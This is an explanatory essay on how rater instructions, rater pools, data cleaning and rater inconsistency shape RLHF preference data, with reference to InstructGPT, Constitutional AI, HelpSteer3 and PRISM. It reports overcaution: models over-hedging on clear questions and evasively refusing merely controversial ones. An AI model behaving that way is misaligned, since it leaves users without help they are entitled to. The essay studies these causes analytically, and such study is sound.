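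## How far do instructions, rater pools and data cleaning shape the result?

The company collecting preference data writes the instructions, chooses the raters and decides which of their judgements to keep. Each of these decisions can make raters seem to like hedged or balanced answers more or less than they do. For example, a rater might give a reply a high mark for fairness and a low one for usefulness, so the result can depend on which quality the company asks raters to judge.

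### Telling raters to reward humility

OpenAI's researchers suspected early on that their own instructions had caused some hedging. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF, sometimes answered a simple question by claiming that there was no single answer and listing several, even when one was fairly clear. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say, although the researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode.

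Ouyang and colleagues had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", or openness about the limits of one's knowledge. They suspect that raters therefore favoured hedged answers and that the reward model learned to do the same. If so, training rewarded hedging because OpenAI had asked for it, and raters may not have preferred it themselves. Ouyang and colleagues didn't count how often the model over-hedged, and they call for more research on how instructions affect ratings.

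Their paper also shows that even-handed wording can have another cause. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that there was no clear answer, then described what "some experts" believe and what others suggest. The reply reads like a balanced answer, but there is no real debate. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training prompts with false premises, which gave the model little training in challenging them.

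OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. It chose them partly by how often they agreed with the researchers on a labelling task. The researchers also answered the raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the raters'.

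Even these raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and usually only one of them judged each comparison. If every comparison were equally difficult, 73% agreement would mean that a rater picked the more popular answer about 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73). About one label in six would then favor the less popular answer, and probably more on contested questions.

### Evasive replies to harmful requests

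Anthropic's early assistant often refused to answer controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could also get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) attributes both behaviors to crowd workers rewarding evasive replies to harmful requests. Anthropic also wrote in a policy memo that crowd workers "often reward evasive responses to unethical requests".

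These statements are weak evidence that people like evasion, because Anthropic collected ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness separately. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains that workers on the helpfulness task asked for ordinary help and had to choose the more helpful and honest answer. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke harmful replies, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery. "I can't answer that" is an excellent reply if harmlessness is the only criterion. But the model also became evasive about questions that were merely controversial.

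When Bai and colleagues evaluated later models, they told crowd workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. They say this is why a model trained to be both helpful and harmless didn't have a bigger lead in harmlessness over one trained only to be helpful. To measure the instruction's effect, researchers would need ratings of the same replies with and without it.

Bai and colleagues also replaced human judgements of harmlessness in training with those of a language model, which chose between replies using about ten written principles. People still judged helpfulness. Crowd workers preferred the resulting assistant to assistants trained on human judgements of harm. But the researchers had designed it to be less evasive and told the workers to favour less evasive replies, so its success partly reflects the instructions.

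Both cases date from 2022, and newer guidance on disputed topics is different. For example, the Anthropic instruction that Phan and colleagues tested lets the model describe a political debate without giving its own opinion. Raters applying that rule would choose a neutral answer on abortion over one that took their side, regardless of which they liked better. But the rule is written for the model, and a company may give its raters different instructions.

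### How cleaning can remove a disagreement

Developers often discard ratings they consider unreliable. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Three to five raters scored each pair of answers from −3, meaning the first was much better, to +3, meaning the second was. They couldn't score a pair zero, but they could say that neither answer was valid.

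The researchers removed a pair if any rater called both answers invalid. From the remaining pairs, they kept the three scores that agreed most closely and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points. They reasoned that a large disagreement meant the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something important. They then averaged the three scores and rounded to the nearest whole number.

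This is sensible for factual questions, where the odd one out has often made a mistake. But suppose that one answer argues for stricter gun control and the other sets out both sides. Raters might disagree strongly because they want different things from an answer. These invented scores show what the cleaning rules would do:

| Raters' scores | What happens to the pair |
|---|---|
| −2, −2, +2 | Dropped, because the scores differ by four points |
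| −2, −2, +2, +2 | Dropped, because any three scores include both −2 and +2 |
| −2, −2, +2, +2, +2 | Kept with a score of +2, and the two dissenting scores disappear |
| −1, −1, +1 | Kept with a score of 0, but not used to train the reward model |

A pair survives only if at least three raters agree, so the number of raters matters a lot. If the population is evenly split and everyone scores either −2 or +2, a pair with three randomly chosen raters survives 25% of the time, and a pair with four survives 62.5% of the time. With five raters, at least three always agree, so the pair always survives and appears to have a clear winner. By comparison, if 90% of the population prefers the same answer, a pair with three raters survives 73% of the time.

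Cleaning can therefore remove some contested questions, or keep them but hide that people disagreed. It mainly affects comparisons that divide raters, such as one between a two-sided answer and an opinion. A comparison between a good answer and a refusal is more likely to survive, because people with opposing views can agree on it. The remaining data would then contain more information about how raters judge refusals than about how they judge balance. This is a prediction from the cleaning rules used by Wang, Zeng and colleagues, who don't measure how many contested questions those rules removed.

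They also removed potentially unsafe prompts and answers, including those with bias or stereotypes. This may have excluded some questions about race, gender or immigration before any rater saw them.

Ratings also varied with who managed the raters. Raters from Scale AI, who handled general, science and coding tasks, tended to call one answer clearly better. Raters from Translated, who handled tasks in languages other than English, more often reported slight preferences. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to make stronger judgements, but the prompts in other languages may also have been easier, leaving less difference between the answers. The strength of a preference may therefore depend as much on the contractor or the prompts as on the rater's opinion.

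### What raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied the disagreements that developers usually remove or average away. It used 10,000 pairs from MultiPref, each judged by four raters, and 12,000 from HelpSteer2, each judged by three to five. The usual release of HelpSteer2 has only about 10,000 pairs because it omits those with high disagreement, but Zhang and colleagues obtained the full set.

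Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these pairs and assigned causes to the disagreement. A pair could have more than one. These are some of them:

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
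| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| More than one reasonable reading of the request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, but in different ways | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between raters come from differences in taste or interpretation, not carelessness. But they relied on their own judgement to identify the causes, and three of them agreed only moderately when they labelled the same examples. Their percentages are also rough because the samples were small.

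In one example, which resembles the choice between a balanced answer and a direct one, a user asked why Latinos are privileged. One reply said that Latinos, like all people, can experience both privilege and oppression, while the other said that they are not privileged. Zhang and colleagues classify both replies as refusals, but the first is much more even-handed. Data cleaning might remove such pairs, even though such pairs show that people disagree about how a chatbot should handle a loaded question.

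In another pair, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. A 356-word reply listed factors to consider, and a 53-word reply said it depends on personal preference. Zhang and colleagues attribute the raters' disagreement to length. Both replies avoid a recommendation, so the raters' choices are weak evidence of whether they wanted one.

Keeping divided pairs in the data doesn't solve the problem if the reward model scores them much like pairs raters agreed on. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on combined HelpSteer2 scores, which use a five-point scale. It scored the two answers almost as far apart when raters were strongly divided (1.34 points on average) as when they agreed on a winner (1.57 points). For pairs that most raters considered tied, the average gap was 0.86 points. They also tested an alternative that predicts a range of scores instead of a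 single number, and it was better at identifying pairs that divided raters.

Cleaning also makes raters look more unanimous. Wang, Zeng and colleagues report agreement of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and attribute this partly to removing outliers and pairs that divided raters. Zhang and colleagues found agreement of 0.389 in HelpSteer2 when they included every rating. The projects used different questions and rating methods, so cleaning can't account for the whole gap.

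### Different raters, different favourites

Changing the raters can change which answers win, even if the instructions stay the same. PARETO's approval scores imply that a politically lopsided pool can favour advocacy over balance. Less obvious traits may matter too. *Your Mileage May Vary* (Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025) analysed more than 1,300 comparisons of advice written by nine models on 100 interpersonal dilemmas, such as what to do when a relative asks for money you can't spare. The raters also answered a questionnaire about how well they understand other people's feelings and how much they share them.

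Raters with high empathy scores put Llama-3-70B in their top two, although it came fifth overall. Those with low scores put Qwen1.5-110B first or second. Its position also differed by up to seven places between British and American raters, but only 26 raters were American, so a few people could have changed it substantially. The researchers suggest that empathy helps explain the national difference, but this is doubtful because they treat the British raters as more empathetic in one passage, while their table gives the Americans higher scores.

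The three top-ranked models give mixed evidence on whether people seeking advice want a confident adviser. The favourite, Claude 3 Opus, sounded assertive. In its replies, 70.5% of the verbs that followed "I" put the speaker in a position of authority, and it used fewer words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" than most of the other models. But second-placed GPT-4o used the most tentative language of the nine models, and third-placed Qwen1.5-110B used authority verbs after "I" only 12.5% of the time. With so few models, their other differences could easily outweigh the effect of tone.

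### How raters read

Raters can reward a verdict only if they read it. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded how 300 people read 1,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Participants moved the mouse over blurred text to reveal the words. Three people judged each pair.

Participants reread something in 54% of the trials. They reread the answer they eventually chose 38.4% of the time, the rejected answer 25.4% and the user's prompt 26.1%. They were especially likely to skip the later parts of answers. Participants who reread the answers tended to agree more with the other raters. Long reading times and frequent movement between sections were associated with less agreement, perhaps because the choice was difficult.

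These habits could affect how raters judge balanced answers, which often put the verdict at the end. A rater who stops after two fair-sounding paragraphs may not notice whether a conclusion follows. Raters who don't look back at the prompt could also miss that an answer dodges the question, since Rogers and Norton found that listeners noticed a dodge more often when the question stayed on the screen.

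The study doesn't test this directly, because its prompts weren't about contested topics. Participants also had to reveal the text with a mouse, which takes effort, so they may have skipped more than they normally would. But the answers averaged only 130 to 142 words, slightly below PARETO's 150-word limit, so people may miss the end of even fairly short answers.

### Do raters make up their preferences on the spot?

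Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters sometimes have no settled opinion to record. They draw on older research on surveys. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. The psychologist Paul Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever considerations come to mind.

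A rater may see a balanced answer as carefully neutral or as evasive, depending on whether they happen to think about fairness or usefulness, and the same person could judge it differently on different days. Ghafouri and colleagues call such a judgement a constructed preference. They distinguish it from a "non-attitude", where the rater has no real basis for preferring any score, and from a mistake such as not reading the answer.

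Researchers searched PRISM for participants who had scored similar prompts and answers more than once. Of 683 such pairs, 136 had scores at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale. The researchers then studied 44 cases in which a participant had given different scores to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. These scores differed by 35 points on average. For the prompt "Hello", one participant gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

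Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences and four as mistakes. In the remaining case, they thought the participant had a genuine but unsettled view. Their example most relevant to even-handedness involves the question of whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. The model's reply was that it had no strong opinion and that judging someone's character requires looking at their words and actions over time. One participant scored this reply twice, giving it 87 one time and 54 the other.

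It is unclear from the scores why the participant rated the reply differently on the two occasions. It may have seemed balanced on one and evasive on the other. PRISM participants could rate several answers side by side, so the reply may also have looked better next to a refusal than next to a thoughtful opinion. How useful a reply was could also depend on what came earlier in the conversation. In another case, a model agreed to change the subject during a discussion of slavery and received scores of 90 and 59. That reply could have been tactful at one point and evasive at another.

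Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values. The researchers selected cases because the scores differed, so the sample shows that ratings of the same neutral answer can change a great deal, but not how often they do. They also inferred the type of inconsistency partly from the content, which makes it less surprising that they mostly classified greetings as non-attitudes and value questions as constructed preferences.

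Their other dataset, PluriHarms, has a larger sample but is less relevant because it contains no ratings of balanced answers. Instead, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were on a 100-point scale. For three pairs of requests that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a differently worded version at 0. These ratings show that wording can affect judgements of harm.

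Inconsistent raters in PluriHarms tended to judge requests as less harmful. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is more than random noise. But the scale may explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower harm ratings, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Traits such as age and ideology explained almost none of the inconsistency, so recruiting different people might not reduce it much.

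### What large samples can and cannot fix

The usual reply is that individual ratings may be unstable, but averages over many people are not. A simple model shows when this is right:

score = preference + effect of the task + random variation

In PARETO, balanced answers' lead of 0.075 over advocacy, on a scale from 0 to 1, is far too large to be explained by random variation in the ratings. The average of n independent ratings with standard deviation s has a typical error of s/√n, and PARETO has about 3,700 ratings for each type of answer. Even if s were 0.35, each average would typically be off by only about 0.006, and the difference between two averages by about 0.008.

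The lead also appears across many issues, and PRISM and LMArena both show a strong dislike of refusals, though they conflict on other points. Raters choosing at random wouldn't produce such consistent patterns. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many clear differences in quality produce stable preferences. They also say that someone who picks one answer over another in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that can be worth training on.

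Averaging does not remove an influence that pushes all raters in the same direction. For example, PARETO's survey statements about fairness and bias may have made balance seem important. A survey that asked whether the answer had reached a useful conclusion might have drawn attention to the lack of a verdict. If PARETO's questions did raise approval of balance, a sample ten times larger would only estimate the raised score more precisely.
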